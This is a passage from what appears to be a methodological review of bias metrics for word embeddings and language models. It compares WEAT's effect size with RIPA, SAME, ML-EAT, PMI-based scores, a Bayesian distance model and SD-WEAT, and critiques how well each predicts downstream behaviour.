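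The ordinary correlation is more relevant for ranking. If the scores are normally distributed, two rules with a correlation of 0.92 order about 13% of word pairs differently, and two with a correlation of 0.84 order about 18% differently. The training algorithm explained 43% of the variation in how well the rules agreed on a word, while the text collection explained 3%. A comparison between a GloVe system and a skip-gram system may therefore depend more on the choice of rule than a comparison within one algorithm does.

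Agreement is worse when the scores come from sentences. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) scored 20 random subsets of stereotypically male and female professions with 11 sentence templates. Templates that measured the same bias should have ranked the subsets similarly. With whole-sentence vectors, many correlations between templates were weak and some were negative. "There is the …" and "The … is there" had a slightly negative correlation, though they contain the same words. Vectors for the inserted word gave more consistent results.

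This design probably exaggerates the disagreement. Random subsets of the same lists differ little in their true bias, so a little noise can reorder them. With 20 subsets, two unrelated templates could also correlate by chance at up to about ±0.44.

### Scores and behaviour in applications

Intrinsic bias measures use only a model's vectors, while extrinsic measures use the behaviour of a system built on those vectors. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues tested whether WEAT d predicts extrinsic bias.

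One of their applications was coreference resolution, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to. The WinoBias test contains sentences in which, for example, a physician hires a secretary because *he* or *she* is overwhelmed with clients. A biased system does better when the pronoun fits the stereotype than when it doesn't, and the difference is its bias score. The other application was hate speech detection in English and Spanish, where they compared performance on tweets about different groups.

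To get a range of bias levels, they increased and decreased the bias in the embeddings, either by removing stereotypical or counter-stereotypical sentences from the training text or by moving the finished vectors closer together or further apart. After each change they measured d, retrained the application and measured the gaps in precision (the share of the system's positive answers that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that it finds).

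| Application | Relationship between d and the performance gap |
|---|---|
| English coreference, word2vec | Moderate and positive for precision and recall |
| English coreference, fastText | None |
| English hate speech, gender | None overall |
| Spanish hate speech, gender | None or negative |
| Spanish hate speech, migrants | None overall |

English hate speech showed no overall relationship because the direction depended on the debiasing method. A higher d went with a larger recall gap when the researchers moved the finished vectors, but with a smaller gap when they edited the training text. The same drop in d could therefore accompany an improvement or a deterioration, which is a serious problem for studies that use d to compare methods.

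Behaviour also differed between the two embedding algorithms before any modification. With fastText, precision was ten points higher for hate speech against men than for hate speech against women, but with word2vec it was four points lower.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use WEAT to measure progress in debiasing, though they still consider it a good tool for describing bias in human texts. The evidence supports their conclusion about debiasing for these tasks. But the original WEAT lists cover careers, family, mathematics, science and the arts, while the hate speech test concerns abuse, and a score for one stereotype need not predict a system's behaviour on another.

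### Word lists that match the task

In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) repeated the comparison with matching word lists. For coreference, they used the male and female job titles from WinoBias as target words and *he*, *him*, *she* and *her* as attribute words. For hate speech, they selected words typical of hateful tweets and words typical of tweets about or by each group. They generated 45 embeddings with different levels of bias and calculated rank correlations separately for word2vec and fastText.

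| Behavioural gap | Correlation with d, matching lists | Correlation with d, original WEAT lists |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

The coreference result shows that d can track behaviour closely. It also weakens the one clear positive result from the earlier study, because this time the correlation for word2vec using the original lists was close to zero.

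The columns may also differ for another reason. When Katô and Miyao debiased the embeddings or increased their bias, they altered different words for each set of lists. For the matching lists, they altered the associations of WinoBias job titles and similar words, then used those titles both to calculate d and to test the system, which makes a high correlation likely. For the original lists, they altered words related to careers, mathematics and the arts, which may have left the job titles and the coreference gap almost unchanged. Calculating both versions of d on the same 45 embeddings would show how much the lists matter by themselves.

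Even when the correlation is strong, a system can still be biased when d is zero. At that point, the coreference system's F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was still about 0.1 higher on stereotypical sentences. This may be partly because a coreference system handles individual job titles, and Schröder and colleagues proved that d can be zero while individual words are strongly biased.

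The hate speech correlations are small, but their signs follow a pattern. If the vectors associate African-American words with hate, the detector should flag more tweets containing them. It would then catch more of the real hate speech among those tweets but also raise more false alarms, so a higher d should move the recall and precision gaps in opposite directions. Katô and Miyao write that the results don't match these expectations well, yet all eight precision and recall correlations with matching lists have the predicted sign. Only one is statistically significant, and the eight are not independent, since precision and recall usually move in opposite directions. Still, the pattern suggests a weak link that disappears when F1 combines precision and recall.

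Katô and Miyao suggest that the tasks explain the difference. Coreference resolution has to connect a job title to a pronoun, which is close to what WEAT measures. A tweet can contain a hateful word without being hateful, so the detector must consider much more than the association between two words.

Agreement with behaviour also depends on matching data for other intrinsic measures. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined one that had correlated strongly with behaviour when researchers calculated both from the same dataset. When it calculated the measure from WinoBias instead, the squared correlation fell to 0.025. A strong correlation on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a score captures a general property of the model.

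### Comparisons between language models

The 45 embeddings are variants produced with one algorithm at a time. Different systems are harder to rank because their vector spaces, training data and responses to further training all differ.

Delobelle and colleagues compared five language models: two sizes of BERT, a multilingual BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. They trained each model to predict people's professions from short biographies, then measured how much more often each model identified the profession correctly for one gender than for the other. Some intrinsic scores correlated strongly with this gap, but others did not. One that did was Tan and Celis's version of the sentence test, which uses the vector of the inserted word.

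Most of the correlations were negative. Delobelle and colleagues say this is expected because the behavioural measure rises with bias, but this holds only if the intrinsic scores fall as bias rises. If both measures rise with bias, a negative correlation means that models with more biased vectors tended to behave less unfairly. The paper is also inconsistent, stating that current measures don't correlate with unfair outcomes but recommending Tan and Celis's version because it seems to correlate with them.

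Five models are too few to settle the question. With five, a Pearson correlation has to exceed 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. A measured correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% interval from about −0.68 to 0.96, so the true relationship could be strong in either direction.

Later studies still use small samples. *A two axis framework for comparing bias metrics* uses seven models, for which the threshold is 0.75. It separates two differences that most studies mix together. One is whether bias is measured before or after fine-tuning (further training for a particular task), and the other is whether the measure uses vectors, probabilities or outputs. If d from the original model doesn't predict the fine-tuned model's decisions, either difference could be responsible. Calculating d again after fine-tuning would help to show which.

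The title of *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) states another negative result. The paper's literature review says the field increasingly treats bias as "a family of context-dependent measurements". On that view, d can differ from the bias measured in hiring decisions without either measurement being wrong.

### What a weak correlation can mean

A low correlation does not by itself prove that a score is invalid. Random error in either measure also lowers it:

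$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\times\sqrt{R_1R_2}$$

Here $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of the two measures, the share of each one's variance that is not random error. If the true correlation is 0.8 and the reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.44. Researchers would need about 38 models to detect a correlation of that size 80% of the time.

The behavioural measure can be just as noisy as d, and Du and colleagues recommend testing its reliability too. Katô and Miyao did part of this by training the applications ten times on each unmodified embedding and plotting how much the gap varied.

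The ceiling on d can also hide a relationship between d and behaviour. If a treatment keeps strengthening an association after d has reached 1.9, the behavioural gap may continue to grow while d barely moves. This lowers an ordinary correlation of the kind Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues calculated. The rank correlations that Katô and Miyao used avoid this problem as long as the order stays the same.

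These arguments don't establish d as a general predictor of behaviour. Random error and the ceiling can shrink a positive correlation, but they cannot explain why the direction of the correlation depended on the debiasing method in English hate speech. If a score is too noisy to predict anything measurable with a realistic number of models, it is also of little use for ranking them, even if it would be valid with perfect data.

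### Models trained to a known level of bias

When two imperfect measures disagree, comparing them cannot show which one is wrong. A stronger test is to build a known amount of bias into a model and check whether the score recovers it. Schröder and colleagues did this with 330 versions of BERT in the earlier draft of their 2024 work.

They gave each of 258 occupations a probability of appearing with a male pronoun, such as 60% for *nurse*. They inserted the occupations into 30 sentence templates, chose pronouns at random with these probabilities, and trained BERT to predict the pronouns. Across occupations, the average probability ranged from 25% to 75%, and the standard deviation from 10 to 35 percentage points. They trained five models for each of the 66 combinations of average and standard deviation.

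The researchers confirmed that each model had learned the bias by having it fill in pronouns in new sentences. They required its answers to explain at least 70% of the variance in the training probabilities. WEAT's association scores for single words explained about 40% of that variance on average, a correlation of roughly 0.63. The scores recovered the built-in bias fairly well in some models and poorly in others, even though all the models started from the same BERT.

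The five models in each group had the same assigned probabilities, so their association scores should have been similarly spread, but the spread differed by 15% on average. The equivalent figure for their pronoun predictions was 10%, so some of the variation probably reflects real differences in what the models learned.

For whole sets of words, d was significantly related to how much the pronoun predictions varied between occupations, but not to their average. The lack of a relationship with the average is expected, since d cancels any bias that all the occupations share. The relationship with variation is harder to interpret, because Schröder and colleagues divided the occupations into X and Y by real-world stereotypes but assigned the built-in biases at random. X and Y therefore received the same bias on average, leaving no built-in difference for d to measure. Stronger random biases could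 even lower d by increasing the spread around whatever stereotype BERT already had. The draft reports only squared correlations, which do not show whether the relationship was positive or negative.

A fairer test of WEAT would assign different probabilities to X and Y and vary the gap between them separately from the variation within each set. Doubling both the gap and the variation leaves d unchanged, so researchers would have to decide in advance whether two models that differ in this way are equally biased.

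To support rankings of different systems, the experiment would also need several model families, because all 330 models came from the same one. It would need a behavioural test with words that were not used in training or in calculating d, and repeated runs to measure random error. The most useful result would be how often d ranks two models correctly at each size of the true difference between them.

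## Scores proposed as replacements

Researchers have proposed several scores to replace or supplement WEAT d, and each fixes a particular fault. RIPA removes a distortion caused by unequal word frequency. SAME detects biases that cancel out in d, and ML-EAT reports the similarities from which d is calculated. A fourth score uses counts of which words occur together instead of vectors. Of the four, only this score has values that mean the same thing in different systems, but it works for text collections and not for language models.

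### RIPA

Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed the relational inner product association (RIPA) in 2019. It measures how far a word's vector extends along the line from one attribute word, y, to another, x:

$$\text{RIPA}(w) = \frac{w\cdot(x-y)}{\lVert x-y\rVert}$$

When there are several pairs of attribute words, RIPA uses the first principal component of their differences, which is the direction that best captures them all.

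Cosine similarity divides by the lengths of the attribute vectors, which depend on how common the words are. RIPA does not divide by these lengths, so a word with the same inner product with x and y scores zero even if x is far more common than y. The neutral word in the earlier example has an association score of −0.025 but a RIPA of 0.

RIPA also has an interpretation in terms of the training text. If skip-gram vectors reproduce the text's statistics perfectly, then

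$$\text{RIPA}(w) = k\,\log\frac{p(w\mid x)}{p(w\mid y)}$$

Here $p(w\mid x)$ is the probability of finding $w$ near $x$, and $k$ depends on the model and on how often $x$ and $y$ occur together. This let Ethayarajh and colleagues compare a word's gender association in Wikipedia with its association in vectors trained on Wikipedia. They averaged over ten gender pairs and ignored the sign.

| Words | Average association in the text | Average association in the vectors |
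|---|---|---|
| 164 words with a gender by definition, such as *queen* | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| 68 stereotyped words, such as *nurse* | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| 200 randomly chosen words | 0.125 | 0.119 |

Training roughly doubled the gender association of gendered and stereotyped words but left other words about the same. *Nurse* went from −0.190 to −1.047, where negative means female, and *architect* went from slightly female to slightly male. The researchers attribute this to words used in similar contexts ending up close together even if they rarely occur side by side. WEAT d could not have shown this amplification because it has no counterpart for measuring the text itself.

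The same result makes it hard to read RIPA as a probability ratio. The score for *nurse* computed from the vectors is more than five times what the formula predicts, so converting it to a probability ratio would greatly overstate how female the word's contexts are. The text column also depends on two estimated constants, one of which the researchers chose to make the formula fit the gender pairs.

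RIPA has no common scale across systems. Its limits are plus and minus the length of the word's vector, so doubling the length of every vector in a model doubles every score but leaves every cosine unchanged. The number k, which multiplies the log ratio, also varies between text collections. With the constants that Ethayarajh and colleagues used, k is $1/\sqrt{-c-1}$, where c is a measure of how strongly x and y occur together. If c is −10 in one collection, k is 1/3, and a word with a log ratio of 1.2 scores 0.40. If c is −17 in another, k is 1/4, and a word with the same log ratio scores 0.30.

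Ethayarajh and colleagues expected RIPA to depend little on the choice of gender pair, but Zhang and colleagues found otherwise when they tested it with *king* and *queen*. Within one model, switching from cosine similarity to RIPA often changes little, because the two methods' word scores correlate closely. RIPA also has no significance test, because Ethayarajh and colleagues reject tests based on vectors alone.

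### SAME

The formal requirements for comparing models, a fixed range and a zero that rules out bias, led to a score designed to meet both. Schröder, Schulz and Hammer (2022), in *The SAME Score*, which they revised in 2024, divide each word's association score by the distance between the two attribute averages:

$$\text{SAME}(w) = \frac{s(w)}{\lVert \hat{a}-\hat{b}\rVert} = \cos(w,\ \hat{a}-\hat{b})$$

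The score for a set of words is the average of these values with their signs removed, so a female lean in *nurse* cannot cancel a male lean in *engineer*, and the researcher does not have to divide the words into X and Y. The score lies between 0 and 1 in any vector space, and it is zero only if every word is equally similar to both attribute sets.

The following association scores, from three invented models, illustrate how much the choice of formula matters. Positive scores indicate a male association. X contains *engineer* and *pilot*, and Y contains *nurse* and *secretary*.

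| | Model K | Model L | Model M |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Engineer* | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| *Pilot* | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| *Nurse* | −0.03 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| *Secretary* | −0.05 | −0.10 | 0.14 |
| Distance between attribute averages | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| **WEAT d** | **1.94** | 1.41 | 0.49 |
| **Raw difference** | 0.08 | **0.20** | 0.02 |
| **SAME** | 0.10 | 0.25 | **0.38** |

Each formula picks a different model as the most biased. K has the highest d because its two sets separate cleanly, although every lean is small. L has the widest gap in cosine similarity. M scores highest on SAME because all four words lean male, but it hardly distinguishes the stereotypically male jobs from the female ones. M would probably be the least worrying model to someone concerned about stereotypes, but the most worrying to someone concerned that a model treats every worker as a man.

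Keeping the signs and averaging each set separately preserves much of this information. The averages for X and Y are then 0.10 and −0.10 in K, 0.33 and 0 in L, and 0.40 and 0.36 in M.

SAME also handles more than two groups by measuring how much of a word's vector lies in the space spanned by the differences between the groups' averages. The choice of reference group changes the breakdown by group but not the total. Ono and colleagues describe another extension, SD-WEAT, as a 2025 variant for healthcare that accepts attributes with more than two levels.

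### How well SAME predicts behaviour

Schröder and colleagues tested whether SAME can be used to tell which of two language models is more biased in its behaviour. They used 22 pretrained models for two classification tasks, predicting occupations from biographies and detecting toxic comments, and added debiased versions to get 66 classifiers. For a third task, they measured how often each of 26 models that predict hidden words assigned a higher probability to the stereotypical version of a sentence. They compared only models whose behaviour was more than one standard deviation from the average, which should make the more biased model easier to identify. Random guessing would identify it 50% of the time.

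| Behavioural test | SAME | WEAT d or its multi-group version | Direct Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, gender | 66% | 51% | 51% |
| Toxic comments, race | 61% | 59% | 51% |
| Toxic comments, religion | 89% | 64% | 36% |
| Toxic comments, gender | 58% | 53% | 57% |
| Sentence pairs, race | 19% | 47% | 56% |
| Sentence pairs, religion | 83% | 67% | 83% |
| Sentence pairs, gender | 17% | 100% | 0% |
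| Sentence pairs, age | 75% | 0% | 50% |

Schröder and colleagues conclude that SAME is best suited to ranking models. It does have the best average rank of the three scores, but its average accuracy is only about 59%, compared with 55% for WEAT and 48% for Direct Bias. For race and religion, the researchers used the multi-group version of WEAT, which does not divide by a standard deviation, so only the four tests on gender and age compare SAME with d itself. On those four, SAME averages 54% and d averages 51%.

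The extreme values probably come from very few comparisons. In the sentence pairs, the percentages for gender and religion are all multiples of a sixth and those for age are all multiples of a quarter, so there may have been as few as six pairs of models each for gender and religion, and four for age. SAME's 17% on gender may also reflect its lack of a sign, because the behavioural test counts stereotypical preferences, while SAME rises just as much when a model reverses a stereotype.

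Across all the models, the overall scores rarely correlated significantly with behaviour. The results for individual occupations were better. In most models, occupations whose biographies leaned female in the vectors also had a higher success rate for women, but this was true of WEAT's association scores as well as SAME's. For religion in the sentence pairs, the researchers report a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4 between SAME and behaviour on single sentences, but they report it only for models where it was significant, which makes the link look stronger and more consistent than it is.

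When the researchers replaced job titles with full biographies, SAME changed by 0.045, while d, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, changed by 0.113. This is weak evidence that SAME is more stable, because real SAME values may occupy only a small part of that range. A random vector in n dimensions has an average absolute cosine of about $0.8/\sqrt{n}$ with any fixed direction. In a model with 768 dimensions, that is 0.03, which is smaller than the 0.045 change in SAME.

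This baseline also undermines comparisons between models. It is 0.11 with 50 dimensions, so words with no systematic association would score almost four times as high as in the 768-dimensional model. The baseline also rises with the number of groups. A random vector scores about 2.4 times as high on a test of five religions as on a test of two genders. The proof that SAME always runs from 0 to 1 is correct, but it concerns only the ends of the scale. A score of 0.10 could still be pure noise in one model and a real association in another. Reporting the score of random words from the same model would help readers tell the two apart.

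SAME keeps two other weaknesses of cosine similarity. It scales the attribute vectors to length 1, so it does not remove the frequency distortion that RIPA addresses. Every word's score can also rise if all the vectors share a component that points towards one attribute set, whereas a shift that is equal for all words cancels out in the effect size d.

### ML-EAT

Wolfe and colleagues took a different approach with their Multilevel Embedding Association Test (ML-EAT). They kept d and added the information that it averages away. Level 1 is the usual d. Level 2 gives each target set T its own effect size:

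$$d_T = \frac{\bar{u}_A-\bar{u}_B}{\sigma_u}$$

Here u is an attribute word's mean cosine similarity to the words in T, and $\sigma_u$ is the standard deviation of u over both attribute sets. Level 3 gives the mean and standard deviation of the cosines for each pairing of a target set with an attribute set.

At Level 2, each target set can lean towards A, B or neither, which makes nine possible patterns. Wolfe and colleagues call a result divergent if the two sets lean in opposite directions, uniform if they lean the same way, singular if only one leans, and non-directional if neither does. A lean counts if it is statistically significant and larger than 0.2.

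Two tests on the GloVe vectors from the 2017 study give almost identical values of d, although the underlying similarities are quite different. Both tests use the same 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words.

| | Flowers / insects | European-American / African-American names (16 each) |
|---|---|---|
| WEAT d | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| Separate effect size for X | 0.60, significant | 0.35, not significant |
| Separate effect size for Y | −0.69, significant | −0.39, not significant |
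| Similarity of X to pleasant and unpleasant words | 0.10 and 0.06 | 0.11 and 0.08 |
| Similarity of Y to pleasant and unpleasant words | 0.08 and 0.13 | 0.00 and 0.01 |
| Raw difference, from these rounded figures | 0.09 | 0.04 |

Flower words are more similar to the pleasant list, and insect words to the unpleasant list. The African-American names are barely similar to either list, which Wolfe and colleagues attribute to how rarely these names appear in the training text. They suggest adding more varied text instead of filtering the existing text. The effect sizes alone, 1.50 and 1.49, give no reason to treat the two cases differently.

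A high d does not always mean that X goes with A and Y with B, though readers often take it that way. Of the ten original tests, only the flowers/insects and instruments/weapons tests show both associations. In the test with the highest d, female names lean strongly towards family, but male names do not lean significantly towards career.

The patterns depend heavily on the attribute list. When the researchers ran the same 32 names with the shorter lists of eight pleasant and eight unpleasant words, the separate effect size for European-American names rose from 0.35 to 1.12 and became significant, so the pattern changed from non-directional to singular, while d fell from 1.49 to 1.28. Some labels also depend on small differences. On the longest name list, European-American names scored 0.46, just below the threshold for significance of about 0.47 in a one-sided test with 25 attribute words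 on each side.

Non-significant results can also make patterns look more stable than they are, because two sets of non-significant associations can still differ from each other. In vectors trained on books from each decade, d for mathematics, the arts and gender was 0.07 around 1960 and 1.25 in the 1990s. Wolfe and colleagues conclude that the pattern had not changed because it was non-directional throughout. By the approximate method used earlier to compare two models, however, the rise in d has a p-value of about 0.08, which suggests a change but does not confirm one.

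An experiment with CLIP, a model that represents images and text together, shows a limitation of both d and the patterns. For pictures of white and black people, d was 1.05 in favour of white people when the pleasant and unpleasant words stood alone, and −1.20 when "a picture that brings to mind" came before each word. Both results were significant, but the raw difference, calculated from averages rounded to two decimals, is zero in both cases. The pattern stayed the same, with both groups closer to the unpleasant words than to the pleasant ones, so it did not reflect the reversal in d.

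Researchers can at least use Level 3 to identify problems with a vector space. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the average cosine was between 0.97 and 0.99 for every combination of sets, compared with 0.18 to 0.49 in the largest. Wolfe and colleagues advise against relying on d in the smallest model. Ono and colleagues note that this diagnostic detects anisotropy but does not correct it, as their whitening method is meant to do.

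### Counting words that occur together

If the question is about a body of text, researchers can leave out vectors entirely. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, published in revised form in 2023, base their score on pointwise mutual information (PMI). PMI compares how often two words occur near each other with how often they would by chance. Subtracting the PMI of a word c with the terms in B from its PMI with the terms in A gives

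$$\text{Bias}(c) = \log\frac{p(c\mid A)}{p(c\mid B)}$$

*Nurse* scores 1.316 in the English Wikipedia, with female terms as A and male terms as B. Since $e^{1.316}$ is 3.73, *nurse* is 3.73 times as likely to appear near a female term as near a male one. Neither d nor any cosine score has such a direct interpretation.

Unless c makes up a large share of the words near A or B, the score is nearly a log odds ratio, which has a standard formula for its 95% confidence interval:

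$$\text{Bias}(c) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{f_A}+\frac{1}{f_B}}$$

Here $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the numbers of times c appears near A and near B. Suppose *nurse* appeared 300 times near female terms and 240 times near male ones. Male terms are about three times as common in Wikipedia, so these counts fit a ratio of about 3.7. The interval for the ratio would run from 3.1 to 4.4. With a tenth as much text, it would run from 2.2 to 6.4.

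The PMI score performed about as well as word vectors on two tests from the 2017 study. It correlated at 0.69 with the share of women in each occupation, compared with 0.71 for both GloVe and skip-gram trained on the same text. Giving less weight to occupations with uncertain scores raised the PMI correlation to 0.79. For names that both sexes use, the correlations were 0.78 for PMI and 0.75 for both vector methods.

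Valentini and colleagues also found that most occupations had a significant gender association by the odds ratio, but only two did when they used skip-gram vectors and reshuffled the gender words. They take this as evidence that permutation tests are too weak for short lists, which is partly right, but the two tests also cover different kinds of uncertainty. The odds ratio tests whether the text contains enough examples for a given set of gender words, while reshuffling tests the gender words themselves on a fixed text. A significant odds ratio therefore doesn't mean that another list of gender words would give the same result. The odds ratio's confidence interval is also probably too narrow, because it treats occurrences as independent when a single article about a nurse may contribute dozens.

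PMI has a clear advantage for comparing datasets because a ratio of 3.73 means the same thing in Wikipedia as in a newspaper archive, provided both analyses use the same word lists and the same definition of "near" (ten words here). The score also does not inherently favor frequent words, since shuffled text would give a ratio close to 1 whatever the word frequencies.

The main weakness of PMI is sparse data. If a word never appears near one set of terms, the ratio is zero or infinite. Word vectors can still reflect an association through shared contexts or synonyms, while PMI requires longer word lists to compensate. The two methods can therefore disagree without either being wrong. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) includes both WEAT and PMI among its measures.

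Researchers cannot use PMI to rank language models from their vectors, because PMI requires word counts and a trained model does not store them. They could count words in text that a model generates, but that would measure the model's output under particular prompts rather than its vectors.

### Reporting the difference without dividing it

Some studies drop the standard deviation. *Gender Representation and Bias in Indian Civil Service Mock Interviews* (2024) defines its WEAT score as the raw difference. A value of 0.10 under that definition could correspond to almost any d, so readers need to check the formula before comparing it with other WEAT results.

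For closed models, *Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026) uses a similar difference, a word's cosine similarity with a stereotypical term minus its cosine similarity with an anti-stereotypical one. It labels a difference of 0.05 or more statistically significant and one of 0.10 or more extreme. A fixed cut-off cannot establish statistical significance, which depends on the number of words and how much their scores vary. The same cut-off would also mean different things in different models, because the spread of cosine similarities varies widely between them.

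A more careful alternative is to report the size of a difference separately from the spread of the scores. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* uses a regression coefficient for gender as its bias score, in the units of the association scores. It tests the coefficient for significance and also reports R², the share of variance that gender explains. It treats a significant result as unbiased if R² is below 0.01, which corresponds to a d of 0.2 for two equal groups. Like d, R² depends on how much the chosen words and sentences vary, but readers can see whether a change in R² came from the coefficient or from the spread.

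### The scores side by side

The third column of the table uses each score's own definition of an unbiased word. A word is unbiased under RIPA if its inner products with the attribute words are equal, and under PMI if it is equally likely to appear near each of them.

| Score | Same range in every system? | Zero only when no word is biased? | Meaningful units? | Uncertainty supplied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
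| WEAT d | Yes, −2 to 2 with equal sets | No, opposite or shared leans cancel | No, it depends on the spread of the chosen words | p-value for the target words only |
| Raw difference | No, the limit depends on the attribute words | No, for the same reason | Cosine similarity, whose spread differs between models | Same p-value as d |
| RIPA | No, the limit is the length of the word's vector | Yes for one word and one attribute pair | A log probability ratio times a constant that varies by model | None |
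| SAME | Yes, 0 to 1, but the score of random words varies | Yes | Cosine with the attribute direction, without its sign | None |
| ML-EAT | Yes for its effect sizes, no for its average cosines | No, leans can cancel within a target set | Partly, it shows the cosines behind d | p-values for target words and for attribute words, separately |
| PMI | No fixed limits, but a ratio means the same in any text | Yes for one word, no for a pooled list | Yes, a ratio of probabilities | Confidence interval for the text, not for the word lists |

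## Comparing systems with the uncertainty included

Researchers who compare two systems need a margin of error for the difference between the scores, whichever metric they use, but few studies report one. They can get it by modelling the individual cosine similarities or by recomputing the score on many versions of the word lists. When two models are given the same test, analysing them together often gives a much narrower interval than analysing them separately. But even a narrow interval cannot show that a given score represents the same amount of bias in both models.

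### Modelling every distance

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak object to averaging similarities before testing them, so their method uses the cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between each pair of words as a data point. Their religion test has 15 target words, such as *rabbi* and *quran*, and 11 stereotype words, which makes 165 pairs. Each pair combines a target word with a stereotype word for either the same group (*muslim* and *terrorist*) or a different group (*muslim* and *greedy*). They add two lists of control words, one of ordinary words about people, such as *breakfast*, and one of neutral words, such as *hamburger*.

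The model has two levels:

$$\text{distance} \sim \text{Normal}(\mu_{w,k},\ \sigma), \qquad \mu_{w,k} \sim \text{Normal}(m_k,\ \tau_k)$$

Here $\mu_{w,k}$ is the average distance between target word w and attribute words of kind k (associated, different, human or neutral). The average over all target words is $m_k$, and $\tau_k$ measures how much the target words differ. The model is hierarchical, so if a target word has few distances of one kind, its estimate moves towards the average for all the target words. This matters for *muslim*, which has only four associated words.

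A Bayesian analysis also needs priors, which describe what values are plausible before seeing the data. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak centre the prior for each $m_k$ on 1, the distance between unrelated words, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Combining the priors with the data gives a range of plausible values for every average, and Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak report the narrowest interval that holds 89% of the probability.

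| Word lists | Embeddings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | Google News, GloVe, Reddit | Associated words somewhat closer, by very little compared with neutral words |
| Mathematics / arts | Reddit | No systematic differences |
| Religion | Google News, GloVe, Reddit | Associated words no closer than different ones |
| Race | Google News, GloVe | Associated words no closer than different ones |
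| Race | Reddit | Both kinds of stereotype closer than the controls, with no clear difference between them |
| Gender | Google News, GloVe | Both kinds about equally close, and much closer than neutral words |
| Gender | Reddit | Both kinds at about 0.6, controls at about 0.9 |

They conclude that lists of the usual length seldom give strong reason to claim a systematic bias. That goes further than the evidence, partly because the model compares "different" and "associated" distances. With two groups and lists of equal length, the gap between these distances is exactly half of WEAT's raw difference. For flowers and insects in GloVe, the raw difference of about 0.09 becomes a gap of 0.045, which looks tiny on a plot of distances even though the same vectors have a WEAT d of 1.50.

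They also judge differences by whether the 89% intervals overlap, which they admit is crude. If two independent intervals of equal width just touch, the difference already has a p-value of about 0.02, so this check can miss a real difference.

The intervals have two faults with opposite effects. First, the model treats a target word's distances to associated words and to different words as unrelated, although a word that is close to one kind of description of people is often close to the other. WEAT subtracts this shared closeness, but the model counts it as uncertainty, so the gap looks less certain than it is. Second, the model has no parameter for individual attribute words. It treats *terrorist* as a new observation with each of the 15 target words, which overstates the certainty of the gap. The researchers checked that about 89% of the real distances fall inside the model's 89% prediction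 intervals, but a model with either fault can pass that check because it tests single distances, not the averages.

### Priors and control words

The choice of priors probably matters little for the overall averages, since a standard deviation of 0.3 is wide compared with the differences being studied. It could matter more for single words with three or four distances. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak publish their code so that readers can try other priors, but they don't report trying any themselves.

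There is more uncertainty about the control words. The researchers chose them by intuition, and the neutral list includes *eid*, *epistles* and *militias*, which are poor controls for a test of religious stereotypes. The list has more than 200 words, so a few bad ones hardly change the average. A bigger problem is that the neutral words differ from the stereotype words in ways other than bias. The gender stereotypes are job titles, and *nurse* and *lawyer* are probably closer to *she* and *he* than *hydroxide* is in any model, because job titles describe people.

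This also undermines the gap between associated and human words, the single number they recommend to anyone who insists on one. In the Reddit vectors, that gap would be large for gender, about 0.3, even though stereotypes about each gender were as close to the words for the other gender as to the words for their own.

The controls are more useful for checking what a treatment does to the rest of the vector space. The researchers refitted the model after "hard debiasing", which removes the part of each vector that lies along directions linked to the bias. For religion in the Reddit vectors, the overall averages for all four kinds of words moved to where the neutral words had been, including the average for ordinary human words, which had not needed correcting. Although an average score would have shown an improvement, the relative distances barely changed for most target words, including *muslim*,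 and the order of associated and different stereotypes reversed for *christian* and *jew*.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak fitted their model to each embedding separately, so it has no parameter for the difference between two embeddings. Adding one would require fitting the model to both sets of distances at once, with a term for how far each word's averages differ between the embeddings. Resampling the words is a simpler way to get the same information.

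### SD-WEAT

SD-WEAT resamples words to measure bias rather than uncertainty. In *Enhancing Bias Assessment for Complex Term Groups in Language Embedding Models*, Gray, Milanova and Wu (2024) pool the two attribute lists, draw four words at random and split them into two pairs. They compute d with these pairs as the attribute sets, repeat this 100 times, and use the standard deviation of the 100 values as the bias score. Researchers therefore don't have to decide which attribute words belong together, which helps with categories such as age that have more than two groups.

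Positive and negative values of d cancel on average, so the standard deviation measures how strongly arbitrary pairs of these words separate the target sets, in either direction. It is easy to mistake for a margin of error. In one of the paper's examples, a draw compares *male* and *female* with *woman* and *boy*, which cannot measure gender because each pair contains one male and one female word. With eight words on each list, only about one draw in seven compares two words from one list with two from the other, and more than a quarter compare equal mixtures.

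Across the ten original tests in GloVe, SD-WEAT correlated with d at 0.79, but the correlation fell to 0.57 without the names-and-careers test. The two measures can differ widely on a single test. In BioBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical text, d was 0.03 and SD-WEAT was 0.58 on the test of science, the arts and gender.

Zero is not the neutral point for these scores. When Gray and colleagues drew the four attribute words at random from GloVe's whole vocabulary, SD-WEAT for mathematics and the arts was higher than the 0.69 they found with gender words. Mathematical and artistic words differ in many ways, so almost any attribute words will separate them. The researchers sensibly use these random draws as the baseline for a significance test. But they measure the baseline's uncertainty by how much it varies between batches of 100 draws, so larger batches would make even a trivial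 excess significant. Guo and Caliskan's pooling over contexts has the same flaw.

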